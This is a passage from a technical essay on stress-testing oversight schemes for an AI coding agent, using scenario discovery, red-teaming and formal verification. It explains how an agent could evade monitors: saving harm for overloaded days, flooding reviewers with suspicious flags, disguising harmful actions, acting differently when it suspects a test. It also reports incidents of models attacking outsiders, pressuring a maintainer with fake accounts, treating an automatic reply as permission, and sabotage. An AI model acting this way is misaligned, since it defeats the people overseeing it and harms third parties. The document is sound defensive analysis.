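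A failure rate slightly above the overall rate isn't enough reason to trust a region. When Arzamasov and Böhm randomized the labels in their electricity grid data, the boxes still had densities (shares of cases with the outcome of interest) of 57 to 64 percent on correctly labelled test cases, compared with 54 percent for the whole set. The outcomes of interest lay towards the middle of the input ranges, so trimming any edge raised the density at first. An analyst can measure this effect by shuffling the labels, searching again, and scoring the resulting boxes on the same new cases as the original region. The original region should score clearly higher than those boxes.

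### Comparing regions from different samples

A region can keep its density on new cases and still have arbitrary boundaries. To detect this, Arzamasov and Böhm run the search on two samples of the same size and calculate

consistency = volume of the overlap between the two boxes / volume of their union

If one sample gives "review capacity below 3 percent" and the other gives "below 4 percent", consistency is 75 percent. If the boxes differ by that much on three conditions, consistency is 0.75³, or 42 percent. The 43 percent average for ordinary PRIM with 400 runs is therefore less alarming than it looks, because those boxes restricted 7.7 conditions on average. If the disagreement were spread evenly, the boxes would agree by about 90 percent on each condition.

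The tie at the fifth peel of the worked example shows why density alone is not enough. Both of the boxes that PRIM could choose contain only failures, but they share just 16 of their combined 48 cases, a consistency of 33 percent. Together they cover exactly the cases in which flags exceed capacity, so comparing them here reveals a better rule than either box provides.

Consistency is useful only for comparing boxes of similar size. Arzamasov and Böhm point out that an algorithm returning the entire sample space every time would be perfectly consistent but useless.

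### Random boxes

If a region fails these checks, more runs are the most reliable cure. When runs are expensive, the analyst can change the search instead. Kwakkel and Cunningham (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery by bagging random boxes*, trace some of PRIM's errors to hill climbing, which means always taking the step that looks best at the time. Hill climbing is why the search can get stuck at a mediocre box, and mixing numerical conditions with categories aggravates the problem. Their remedy forces the search to start from many different positions:

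1. Draw a random sample of the cases, allowing repeats.
2. Choose a random subset of the conditions.
3. Run PRIM on that sample, using only those conditions.
4. Repeat many times.
5. Keep each box unless another box is at least as good on both coverage and density.

The search can be repeated on many samples, with different conditions left out of different runs. An accidental pattern is unlikely to recur across them, and a dominant condition can't hide the others in runs that omit it. Kwakkel and Cunningham tested this method on three published cases and found that it held up better on new data and was less prone to overfitting (fitting the accidents of a sample).

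The independent test by Arzamasov and Böhm was less encouraging. With 400 runs, random boxes scored 42.8 for the area under the trade-off curve, compared with 41.3 for ordinary PRIM, while density and consistency barely changed. With 1,600 runs, random boxes did slightly worse than ordinary PRIM. They restricted far fewer irrelevant conditions (0.4 instead of 2.8 at 400 runs), but this was partly because each search could use only about the square root of the number of conditions. With the eight conditions in the coding agent's table, each search could use only three, so no single box could describe a failure that depends on four conditions.

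An analyst can find out which version to trust by running both on a problem with a known answer. Ter Horst and colleagues provide test shapes for this, and their procedure adds irrelevant conditions until there are as many as 30. The formula from the worked example could also serve as a test. If PRIM can't recover the formula's two regions from 200 random cases with four irrelevant conditions added, 200 cases are probably too few for a more complicated model.

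### Moving the failure threshold

A region can pass every statistical check and still depend on where the analyst drew the line between success and failure. A scheme in the worked example failed if it caught less than 70 percent of harmful actions. The same 256 results give different failures at other thresholds:

| Minimum share caught | Failures | Failures when engineers can read every flag |
|---|---|---|
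| 60% | 48 | None |
| 70% | 74 | Lead of 200 with accuracy of 0.90 or lower |
| 75% | 100 | The same, plus lead of 200 with accuracy of 0.95, and lead of 400 with accuracy of 0.80 |
| 90% | 191 | All but five of the 16 combinations of lead and accuracy |

The rule about overload holds under every change to the threshold. Oversight catches at most about 49 percent of harmful actions in the overloaded cases and at least 60 percent in all the others, so any threshold between those values gives the same 48 failures. The rule about weak monitors is much less stable. It disappears when the threshold is 60 percent and needs an extra clause when the threshold is 75 percent.

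The two rules derived at the 70 percent threshold describe failures less accurately if the threshold changes. If the company relaxes it to 60 percent, the rules still cover every failure, but their joint density falls from 100 to 65 percent. If the company tightens it to 75 percent, every case under the rules still fails, but coverage falls to 74 percent, and a manager relying on the rules would miss 26 failures.

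At 90 percent, the level in the original claim about the coding agent, three-quarters of the cases fail. Kwakkel (2017) notes that PRIM is not particularly useful when so many cases are of interest. In his example of a polluted lake, he instead searched for cases where pollution stayed low. Searching for successes also works here. The region where flags do not exceed capacity, lead is at least 600 and accuracy is at least 0.95 contains 52 of the 65 successes and no failures.

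The remaining 13 successes only just pass. With a lead of 400 and an accuracy of 0.99, the scheme catches exactly 90 percent of harmful actions, so rounding the detection rate from 0.9091 to 0.909 would turn all 13 into failures.

### Changing the model

The worked example assumes that reviewers pick flags at random. If the monitor instead ranks flags by suspicion, and every harmful action it flags lands in the top quarter of the queue, reviewers always have time to read those flags, because they can read a quarter of the queue even in the most overloaded cases. The overload region then disappears, and failures fall from 74 to 32.

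| Position of harmful flags in the queue | Failures in the 48 overloaded cases | Failures in the other 208 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48 | 26 | 74 |
| All in the top half | 20 | 26 | 46 |
| All in the top quarter | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| All in the bottom quarter | 48 | 26 | 74 |

No statistical check on the original 256 cases could have revealed this. Resampling those cases or running new ones relies on the same formula, and so on the same assumptions.

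Averaging the rival models hides their disagreement. The random and top-quarter models give different results for 42 cases. If the analyst averages the share of harmful flags that reviewers read under the two models, 68 cases fail, including 36 of the disputed ones, but the total alone does not show that any were disputed.

Running the models side by side keeps that information. The rule about weak monitors holds for all 64 cases it covers under the two models, so the company can act on it without knowing how good the ranking is. The overload rule holds under only one model. The company can find out which model applies by planting harmful actions and recording where in the queue they land.

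This practice has long-standing support. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) names model pluralism as one of the approach's central features, and Kwakkel describes how EMA Workbench can run one experiment across several models. The analyst can vary either the conditions that all the models share or every condition in any of them. A model of ranking needs the second option because the random model does not include ranking quality as a condition.

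### Shares of cases and probabilities

Some objections apply even to a region that passes all these checks. The simplest is that a share of sampled cases is not a probability. In the worked example, 28.9 percent of cases fail, but adding a fifth level of review capacity, 16 percent, to the sample would lower that share to 25.6 percent without any change to the scheme.

The 28.9 percent is also what someone would calculate if they believed that overload had an 18.75 percent chance of occurring, that a weak pairing of monitor and reviewers had a 12.5 percent chance, and that the two were independent. Nobody chose those beliefs; they follow from the levels in the grid.

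The reply is to apply several sets of probabilities after the search. *Robust policy analysis for complex open systems* recommends working with ensembles of probability distributions as well as ensembles of models. Suppose two managers agree that there is a 10 percent chance of a weak pairing. One thinks there is a 5 percent chance of overload, which gives a total probability of failure of 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5 percent. The other puts the chance of overload at 40 percent, which gives a total of 46 percent. If the company will accept a 20 percent chance of failure, the managers only need to settle whether the chance of overload is above or below about 11 percent.

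### Harm that coincides with the worst conditions

The managers' calculation assumes that harmful actions are spread evenly over good and bad days. For a control protocol, the most serious objection to this assumption is that a capable AI system trying to cause harm has a strong reason to wait for a bad day.

The scheme with a lead of 400 and a reviewer accuracy of 0.95 catches 86 percent of harmful actions when engineers keep up, and 43 percent when there are twice as many flags as they can read. If one day in ten is overloaded and harm is spread evenly across all days, the scheme catches 82 percent overall and passes, but if all the harm falls on overloaded days, it catches 43 percent and fails. To make the scheme fail, the agent only needs to save about 31 percent of its harmful actions for overloaded days and spread the rest evenly across all days.

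An agent might also create the overload by taking many harmless actions that look suspicious. If it understood how the monitor ranks flags, it could make its harmful actions look less suspicious, so that they fall to the bottom of the queue. The last row of the table of queue positions has 74 failures, the same number as random order, but reviewers in those 48 overloaded cases would catch nothing. The failure count doesn't show this difference, which is another reason to store the raw result of every case.

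In worst-case scoring, the analyst labels each case by the scheme's performance on its worst day instead of its average over a month. Kwakkel describes a related tool, worst-case discovery, in which an optimisation algorithm searches the uncertain conditions directly for the values that produce the worst results.

Worst-case scoring is not useful when taken too far, because with wide enough ranges, almost any scheme has some combination of conditions that defeats it. In the example, the scheme catches only 15 percent of harmful actions under the worst combination. A reasonable compromise is to take the worst case only over what the agent could observe or influence, such as the timing of an action, its appearance and the volume of flags, and to sample everything else as before. The results then describe the conditions under which the scheme withstands an agent that makes the best use of its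 opportunities. This adapts scenario discovery to an agent that can choose when to act, unlike uncertainties such as droughts and fuel prices.

### Conditions nobody listed

A search can't find a condition that isn't in the data. The worked example left out the monitored share, even though it appears in the table of conditions for the coding agent. If only 90 percent of actions reach the monitor, failures rise from 74 to 126. This increase can't be detected from the original results, because the two rules' perfect coverage and density apply only to a model in which every action reaches the monitor.

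The company can detect a condition missing from the simulation only by comparing the model with reality. The usual sign is that live tests have different results even though they match on every listed condition.

The first reply is to start with a longer list of factors. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen argue that many traditional scenario exercises overlook surprises because they reduce a large set of factors to a few "megatrends" at the start, losing interesting combinations. Scenario discovery explores all the relevant factors first and discards the unimportant ones afterwards. This defence is sound but partial, because people still have to think of the factors. An essay from i2Insights' *Dealing with deep uncertainty* recommends scenarios as a way to handle unknown unknowns through imagination, "whether performed by humans or by computers". A computer running PRIM can find a combination that nobody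 imagined, but it searches only the factors people have given it.

Every irrelevant condition on the list also increases the chance that PRIM finds an accidental pattern, so the checks on new cases become more important as the list grows.

A second reply is to add a catch-all condition, the share of harmful actions that escape the whole scheme for some unknown reason. This measures how much bad luck each version of the scheme can absorb when engineers can read every flag:

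| Monitor's lead | Reviewer accuracy | Share caught | Unknown escapes it can absorb at a 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.95 | 72% | 3% |
| 400 | 0.95 | 86% | 19% |
| 800 | 0.99 | 98% | 29% |

All three versions pass in the original grid, but the first has almost no margin. The catch-all condition can't identify the missing factor, and any upper limit on the condition's range is a guess. Lempert treats it as certain that experts and decision-makers will be surprised, so a scheme with a wide margin is preferable to one that barely passes.

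### When test results do not carry over

The remaining objection is that a company may misjudge whether it is inside a failure region if the detection rate it measured in tests doesn't hold in deployment. Test attacks may be easier to recognise than real ones, and an AI system that suspects a test may behave differently. In the worked example, the scheme catches 73 percent of harmful actions with a detection rate of 0.909 and a reviewer accuracy of 0.80. If detection falls to 0.83 in deployment, the scheme catches only 66 percent and fails.

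Field data for testing a failure region are scarce because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic's sample contained only 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, so its classifier's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 91 percent. With a reviewer accuracy of 0.90, the scheme would catch between 63 and 82 percent of harmful actions, so the company couldn't tell whether the scheme was above or below the 70 percent threshold. Narrowing the range for the detection rate to 5 percentage points either way would take about 217 dangerous actions, roughly four times as many.

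Until it has enough field data, the company can treat the difference between test and deployment as another condition. For example, the analyst could multiply the tested detection rate by a factor between 0.5 and 1 and let PRIM search over that factor. If the factor appears in a failure region, the conclusion depends on the tests being realistic, and the company should spend its measurement budget on checking how realistic they are. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* describes techniques that apply the same principle to simulations, repeatedly adding runs where more data would help most. If the factor never appears, the company can accept imperfect tests, provided the real detection rate is at least half of the tested one.

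## Comparison with red-teaming

Red-teaming tests a system by attacking it. A red team that attacks an oversight scheme succeeds when it gets a harmful action past the monitor and the reviewers. The team usually attacks the scheme itself, while scenario discovery usually runs a model of the scheme, so a mistake in the model carries over to the results.

Much red-teaming is ad hoc. Skilled people study a system, guess where it is weak and follow up whatever looks promising. METR's testers worked this way when they spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring. Automated red-teaming uses a program to do some of this work. The simplest program tries attacks at random. A better one scores each attempt by how close it came to causing a failure, then tries more attempts like the best ones. AI systems can also invent the tests. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned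 Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) had one AI system write 100 test scenarios and another simulate the computers and people that the tested system would encounter.

### Four questions about failure

Corso, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review automated ways to test cars, aircraft and other machines that software controls. The methods treat the system as a black box, which means they use only its inputs and outputs. A program changes the system's surroundings, for example by adding a gust of wind or a pedestrian who steps into the road. The survey calls these changes disturbances and separates three tasks:

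- **Falsification:** find any disturbance x that makes the system break a stated safety rule.
- **Most-likely failure:** among the disturbances that break the rule, find the one with the highest probability p(x).
- **Failure probability:** add up the probability of all the disturbances that break the rule.

Of the four methods, only falsification and scenario discovery work without probabilities, and scenario discovery answers the different question of where the failures lie. The table applies all four to the worked example, using the two managers from the previous section. Both managers put the chance of a weak pairing at 10 percent, but one puts the chance of overload at 5 percent and the other at 40 percent.

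| Task | Result in the worked example |
|---|---|
| Falsification | One failing case, such as a lead of 400, accuracy of 0.95, 4% false flags and 2% capacity |
| Most-likely failure | First manager: a weak pairing without overload (9.5%). Second manager: overload without a weak pairing (36%) |
| Failure probability | First manager: 14.5%. Second manager: 46% |
| Scenario discovery | Both managers: the scheme fails if flags exceed capacity, or if the lead is 200 and accuracy is at most 0.90 |

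Most red-teaming is falsification. It produces a failure that nobody can dispute, whatever they believe about the probabilities, but it doesn't show whether that failure is one of many or the only one.

### What red-teaming does better

A red team can find failures that nobody thought to model. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, found one in July 2026, during the hacking test of Claude Mythos 5 mentioned earlier. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its first account, UK AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new". The maintainer was a real person, but during the test Mythos 5 described the people it was attacking as simulated. No real-world harm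 resulted. An analyst listing failure conditions in June would probably not have included an agent mistaking real people for part of an exercise.

In another example, Souly and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on simulated hacking challenges in which nobody was available to answer questions. The software answered every question with the same automatic reply, which told the model to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had produced the most misconduct in early testing, the model asked permission for a specific action in 82 percent of runs and treated the automatic reply as permission in 44 percent of runs. Analysts modelling the oversight scheme might include the chance that an engineer wrongly approves a request, but few would have thought to include an agent that treats an automatic reply as approval.

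Red teams also search as an opponent would. An analyst sampling at random needs about 30,000 cases for a 95 percent chance of hitting a weakness that fills 0.01 percent of the space, but a tester who understands how the monitor works might go straight to it. This matters most for control protocols, because an AI system trying to cause harm would look for weaknesses too.

### Replaying an incident with features changed

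After the July test, UK AISI investigated which features of the situation had mattered. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the task from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. AI agents on long tasks run out of room for the full record of their work, so the software periodically replaces it with a summary. The researchers edited this summary and let the model continue in a simulation without internet access.

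They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test and that the internet connection was real. They ran the model 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. Its attack rate did not change, and with all 16 it continued the attack in every run. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate with this instruction could plausibly be from 3 to 31 percent.

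When the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly, about four clarifications were enough for it to answer, more often than not, that the attack would do harm and was out of scope. A company that tested its agent by questioning it would therefore have concluded that the clarifications worked.

Souly and colleagues got a similar result from an explicit rule. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage of an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When they added a one-line rule that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. For these two models, an explicit rule made a large difference but did not stop every attack. A search like PRIM run on such data would probably keep the presence of a rule as a condition and drop the number of clarifications.

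Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was a one-off. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
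| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult. It might attack in a setting with fewer obstacles, so the list of conditions should include the difficulty of an attack. The 8 percent for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs hit a length limit before finishing.

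Anthropic's newer models attacked less than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 percent of runs. In the replays, models that suspected such a test generally did not attack. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the newer models behave better or are just better at recognising tests.

The replays resemble scenario discovery because the researchers varied conditions and recorded which runs failed. But they started from one incident, changed only a few of its features, and did not search for a rule covering combinations such as a weak ban, an easy target and an unsuspecting model.

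### What a clean result means

If n independent attempts all fail to produce harmful behaviour, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n. Opus 5.5 attempted no deliveries in 300 runs, so the limit is about 1 percent. But those runs were three repetitions of 100 scenarios. If repetitions of a scenario always turn out alike, there were really only 100 independent attempts, and the limit rises to 3 percent. Even at 1 percent, an agent that faced 10,000 similar situations could attack 100 times.

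The limit also applies only to situations like the tested ones. *PosteriorBench* (2026) notes that people use released models far more often than testers do, and on more varied inputs, so a behaviour too rare to appear in testing can still occur after release. The choice of scenarios can also change the rate a lot. GPT-6 Astra reached the most serious stage in 52 percent of runs in the ten selected scenarios, but 29 percent of all runs. Neither figure estimates how often this would happen in ordinary use, because Souly and colleagues designed all the scenarios to bring out this behaviour and switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

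An agent may also hold back on purpose. In one study, UK AISI found no cases of three Anthropic models sabotaging research, but warned that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its method might not catch this. When UK AISI later tested whether models would continue a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The studies don't contradict each other, because they covered different models, but a company that had seen only the first might have stopped looking for sabotage.

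Like red-teaming, scenario discovery can find no failures because it missed the small region where they occur. However, the analyst knows which ranges the sample covered and can calculate how large a region it was likely to miss. A red team that follows its hunches doesn't have this record of coverage unless it writes down the conditions of every attempt, including the unsuccessful ones.

### Searching for the edge of safe operation

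Some engineering methods combine the directed search of red-teaming with scenario discovery's focus on boundaries. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) describes the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT). RAPT looks for performance boundaries, the places where a small change in a scenario causes a large change in the outcome. In the paper's example, an underwater vehicle collides with an obstacle but avoids it when the obstacle's position shifts by one-hundredth of a unit.

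RAPT first runs some simulations and fits a surrogate model to the results, then uses the surrogate to choose the next simulations. It gives priority to regions where nearby results differ widely and it has run few simulations. After the last run, it groups the results into types of outcome and returns pairs of neighbouring scenarios that fall into different groups. An engineer can compare the two scenarios in a pair to see what changed the vehicle's outcome from success to failure.

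A simplified version could fill a gap in the worked example, which had no cases with a ratio of flags to capacity between 1 and 2. With the best monitor and reviewers, the scheme passes at 1 and fails at 2. Repeatedly testing the midpoint between the highest pass and the lowest failure gives a failure at 1.5, passes at 1.25 and 1.375, and a failure at 1.44. These four extra runs place the boundary between 1.375 and 1.44, and the formula gives 1.40.

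Chance reduces this advantage, because it blurs the boundary into the zone of mixed results described earlier. Mullins and colleagues compared RAPT's search with a Sobol design, which spreads runs evenly. On artificial test functions, RAPT concentrated its runs on the boundary much better than the Sobol design when the zone was narrow. As the zone widened, the advantage shrank until RAPT spread its runs as evenly as the Sobol design. An oversight scheme with tired reviewers and an unpredictable agent may have a wide zone too.

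An analyst who adds runs near the boundary should use them only to adjust the edges of the region, and should calculate coverage and density from the evenly spread sample. About half of the runs near a boundary fail, wherever the boundary is, so including them would distort both measures.

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, can also direct the search. Corso and colleagues describe a version called adaptive stress testing, which looks for the most likely failure. At each step of a simulation, the program chooses a disturbance and receives a penalty that is larger for less likely disturbances. It receives a further penalty if the run ends without a failure. It therefore learns to cause failures through likely events where it can. For example, a scheme might fail after ten busy days in a row, each with a probability of one-half,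 or after a single event with a probability of one in a million. The ten busy days have a combined probability of about 1 in 1,000, so the program should learn to produce those. A company could use this method to find how a review backlog is most likely to build up, but it would have to supply the probabilities.

### Estimating rare behaviours

The attempt rate had the widest range in the table of conditions. Direct testing is a poor way to narrow it, because a behaviour that occurs once in a million runs takes about 3 million runs for a 95 percent chance of appearing even once. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models, needs far fewer:

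1. Run the model many times and score each run by how close it came to the behaviour.
2. Set a bar that, for example, one-tenth of the runs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the surviving runs to restore the original number, then vary the copies at random while keeping them above the bar.
4. Raise the bar and repeat until it reaches the behaviour itself.
5. Multiply the shares of runs that passed each bar.

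If one-tenth of the runs pass each of six bars, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs at each bar, the estimate takes about 6,000 runs, plus those needed to vary the copies.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related procedure that varies the prompts. It returns a probability, along with sample prompts and responses at each level of severity. The samples are more useful for scenario discovery than the probability, because an analyst can look for what the prompts have in common and state it as a condition.

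All this depends on a good score. *PosteriorBench* uses behaviours that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity or switching languages, but hidden sabotage is much harder to score. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that a model trained to recognise an event would have to distinguish it from everything else among an enormous number of possible outputs, and that training such a model is itself a difficult rare-event problem.

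The stages that Järviniemi and colleagues recorded, from investigating an outsider to delivering malicious code, could serve as thresholds. But some runs reached the last stage without first trying to influence a human reviewer, so an estimate that required every stage in order would leave out those runs. A company would have to use only the stages that an attack can't skip.

Even a precise estimate holds only for one assumed mix of prompts and tasks. Under deep uncertainty, the analyst would repeat the estimate for several kinds of deployment and use the results to set the range for the attempt rate.

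### Alternating between red-teaming and scenario discovery

A company can use red-teaming to improve the list of conditions, then use the failure regions to decide where the red team should look next. Each part has precedents, but the combination is an adaptation.

1. **Attack freely.** The red team attacks the real scheme in a safe environment and records the conditions of every attempt, including the volume of flags, the reviewers' workload and the agent's instructions.
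2. **Replay the successes.** The team repeats each successful attack with features changed, both one at a time and in combination, because some features matter only together. Features that change the success rate become conditions.
3. **Update the model.** The analyst adds the new conditions, runs the cases again and searches for failure regions.
4. **Direct the next red team.** Out of 100 attempts, the team might make 40 near the edges of the regions, 40 well outside them and 20 wherever it likes.
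5. **Compare the results with the regions.** Attacks that succeed well outside every region suggest a missing condition or a wrong assumption. If attacks inside a region keep failing, the region may be too large.

The 40 attempts outside the regions are the most informative, because they test the claim that the scheme is safe there. If all 40 fail, the company can be 95 percent confident that similar attacks succeed less than about 7 percent of the time. The 20 free attempts are there in case the model is wrong in a way that would misdirect the other 80.

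UK AISI's replays can show how a red-teaming finding becomes a condition under which oversight fails. In runs where models attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. A monitor that scans the agent's reasoning for such statements would have found none in the rest of those runs. The researchers also report Anthropic's conclusion that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

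The analyst could therefore add the share of harmful actions that come without any warning in the agent's reasoning as a condition in the worked example. The range could start at 43 to 89 percent, although those figures count whole runs and come from replays of one incident. With a monitor lead of 400, a reviewer accuracy of 0.95 and no backlog, the scheme has a detection rate of 0.909. Suppose that rate holds only for actions that come with a warning, and the goal is to catch 70 percent of all harmful actions. If silent actions make up 43 percent of the total, the monitor would have to flag at least 51 percent of them. If they make up 89 percent, it would have to flag at least 72 percent.

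The next red team would plant silent harmful actions and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 60 percent of them, the scheme fails once silent actions make up more than about 56 percent of the total. The company would have to measure that share for its own agent, because the replays are consistent with shares above and below that threshold.

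## Comparison with formal verification

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input its specification allows. For software, as *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) describes, somebody writes a formal specification of what the code should do, then proves that the code always does it, even in cases nobody thought to test. Researchers have verified an operating system kernel, a C compiler and a set of cryptographic protocols this way.

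File compression is a simple example. Compressing a file and then decompressing it should return the original exactly. Testers could try a million files and still miss one that comes back damaged. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that this property holds for any data and any compression setting. Its developers used Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs.

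A similar proof for an oversight scheme would cover the cases that red-teaming and scenario discovery never run. But the company would first have to mathematically describe the scheme, its surroundings and the harm it wants to prevent.

### World model, specification and verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. This requires three components:

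- **A world model:** a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- **A safety specification:** a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier:** a procedure that proves the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

For the coding agent, the world model would describe the company's computers, the monitor and the engineers. The specification might be that no customer data leaves the company without an engineer's approval.

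Dalrymple and colleagues mainly argue that testing can't provide such a guarantee. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests also can't easily rule out a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test. They compare this with early bridge building. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the rate fell below 0.4 percent per decade.

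"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read. Automated red-teaming is at level 4, and the paper calls for level 8 or above. Scenario discovery is closest to level 3, in which a program fills in a test template with random values. The ranking measures only the strength of the guarantee, so describing where failures lie does not raise a method's level.

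A proof can be useful even if the world model is imperfect. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps should hold in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The coding agent takes 30,000 actions in 30 days. If the model is wrong at most once in a million actions, the property holds for the whole period with a probability of at least 97 percent. If the model could be wrong once in 10,000 actions, that lower bound drops to 5 percent, so the proof gives little assurance.

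### Objections to guaranteed safety

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person who receives it, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could use a measurable substitute for harm, but a capable system may find ways to satisfy it while still doing harm.

The size of AI systems is another obstacle. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the maintainer of a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a small model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. Treating the model's rounded numbers as exact would simplify the proof but make the conclusions irrelevant. This objection applies to proofs about the network itself. Dalrymple and colleagues would also accept a verifier that checks each output before it takes effect, without anyone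 having to understand the network.

The talk also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. To model people, they suggest specifying a range of possible behaviour and proving that the property holds for all of it. An analyst could do the same with reviewer accuracy, since specifying a range is much easier than predicting what a particular engineer will notice.

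Both sides have a point, but about different parts of an oversight scheme. A company could plausibly prove that an agent's command can't run until the logging system has recorded it, but nobody knows how to write a formal specification for "the monitor recognises sabotage".

### Formal verification in 2026

Safeguarded AI, the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice, has narrowed its aims. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the £59 million programme, which Dalrymple originally led. Its 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". In the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid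 progress also disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA cancelled a planned funding round for physical systems, and the programme now concentrates on proof tools and cybersecurity.

Proofs have become much easier to produce. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work used to take experts years, but Claude has now proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives a total length that averages about 1.5 million lines per library. Nobody has to read the proofs, because a program can check them, and that program can be as short as a few hundred lines.

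Formal verification helps with oversight because a company doesn't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder to trick than a set of tests, since a proof has to cover every case. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) proposes using formal methods for AI oversight, and notes that Amazon's cloud business already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing access rules. A company could use similar methods to verify the rules that limit an agent's access.

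In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, De Moura (2026) expects verification to stop being extra work once AI can produce verified software as easily as unverified software. De Moura created Lean, so he has an interest in this outcome. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) are more cautious in *The proof is in the spec*. In their account, an engineer at Anthropic had Claude formalise the code of the company's toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but say it doesn't yet establish that the code is correct. As proofs get easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing the right specification, model and assumptions.

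Mathematics provides an example of this problem. As Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. According to a passage of that post quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem for around 38 of 290 results. For one 1960 conjecture about algebra, the code's headline theorem is instead a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" could easily assume it did.

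A company could make the same mistake with an oversight scheme. In the incidents described earlier, a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's models to the internet during security tests. Proving the sandbox's code correct would not have prevented this unless the specification also covered how staff configured the sandbox.

### A proof for the worked example

The 256-case example is simple enough for a proof by hand. In it, the share of harmful actions caught equals the detection rate times reviewer accuracy times the share of flags that engineers can read.

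One example is the region where the monitor's lead is at least 400, reviewer accuracy is at least 0.80, and review capacity is at least the false-flag rate.

1. Capacity is at least as high as the false-flag rate, so the last factor is 1.
2. The detection rate rises with the lead. At 400 it is 1 / (1 + 10⁻¹), or 10/11, so it is at least 10/11 throughout the region.
3. Reviewer accuracy is at least 4/5.
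4. The share caught is therefore at least 10/11 × 4/5 = 8/11, or about 0.727.

The failure threshold is 0.70, so no case in the region can fail. The proof relies on monotonicity: the share caught never falls when the lead or the accuracy rises, so checking the worst corner of the region is enough.

All 156 grid cases in this region pass. If they had been random draws, they would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that less than about 1.9 percent of the region fails. The proof shows that no point in the region fails, including points between the tested levels, such as a lead of 437 with an accuracy of 0.83.

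Similar arguments cover the rest of the grid:

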